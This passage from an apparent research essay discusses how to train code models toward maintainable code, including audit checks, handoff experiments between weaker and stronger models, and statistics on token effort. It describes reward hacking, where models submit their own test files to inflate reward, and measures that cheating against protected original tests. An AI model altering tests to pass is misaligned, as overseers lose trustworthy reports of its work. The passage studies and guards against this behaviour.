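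The fourth check follows Kadam's advice to measure quality independently of the signal that a technique optimises. Damani and colleagues did this in their arithmetic puzzles. They ran each solution against both the test file the model had submitted and a protected original, and defined the rate of cheating as

average reward from the submitted tests − average reward from the original tests

A trainer can track a similar gap between the follow-up score used as a reward and quality measures kept out of training, such as erosion, duplication and maintainers' verdicts. These measures have different scales, so the warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while they stop improving or get worse. If the trainer later adds one of them to the reward, the trainer needs another measure to replace it in the audit.

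The last check covers Naur's other two abilities, explaining a program and justifying it. The trainer can check some of the answers against a key. For example, a model that understands the tangled calculator should be able to say that the 4, the 13 and the first 9 have to change when the island supplement rises, and the trainer can make exactly those changes and run the tests. A maintainer would have to judge the justifications, perhaps by asking why the model rejected a particular alternative. A model that writes good code but fails these questions may have reproduced a familiar pattern without seeing why it fits. Good answers are weaker evidence, because a model can invent a plausible reason afterwards. The trainer should also keep the answers out of the reward, or the model may learn to sound convincing.

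### Whether stronger successors make the signal fade

As models improve, a strong successor may be able to change any code, however tangled. Every version would then get the same score, so modification success would no longer provide a training signal. Results from the matched clean and messy projects already suggest this trend, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded about equally often on both.

Strong models don't yet fully recover when they take over a weaker model's unfinished work, though. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) interrupted a weaker model partway through issues from SWE-bench Verified and had a stronger one finish. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol.

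| Who worked on the issue | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model, given the weaker one's edits and full log | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model, given only the edits | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

Even without the log, the unfinished edits lowered the stronger model's score by 4 to 7 points. It would have done better to throw them away. This is similar to Naur's advice about dead programs, although starting again is much easier with a single fix than with a whole project. The result is weak evidence about structure, because unfinished edits can contain plain mistakes. A fairer test would give the stronger model finished code that passes all its tests.

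One reply to the objection is to score effort as well as success, since the agent in the experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt used about 7% fewer input tokens on the cleaner code. Effort varies a lot between runs. On one task, ten runs on the same clean code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million input tokens. But detecting a difference in effort may still take fewer runs than detecting one in success. Token use typically varied 2.5-fold across ten runs, which suggests a standard deviation of nearly 30% of the mean. With that much variation, a true difference of 7% would reach two standard errors after about 140 runs on each version, compared with 800 for a 5-point difference in success.

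A trainer can also use a weaker successor, which depends more on the code it receives. When Ganz and colleagues reversed the order and gave the weaker model only the stronger one's edits, its success rate rose from 54.6% to 60.9% for the Claude pair and from 63.6% to 75.4% for the GPT pair. But a successor can be too weak. Trivedi and Schmitt also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed their tasks too often for them to compare its effort on the two versions. An old model also becomes a poorer stand-in for the models that will maintain the code. Harder follow-up tasks avoid this problem because the trainer can keep using a current model that still fails about half the time.

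Tests with human readers will stay useful the longest, because people's ability to read code doesn't rise with each new model. People are too expensive to use in training but can take part in the audit. How much their results should count depends on who will maintain the software. If only models will ever work on a program, and they can change a tangled version as reliably and cheaply as a clean one, the human results should count for less because the tangle no longer causes problems.
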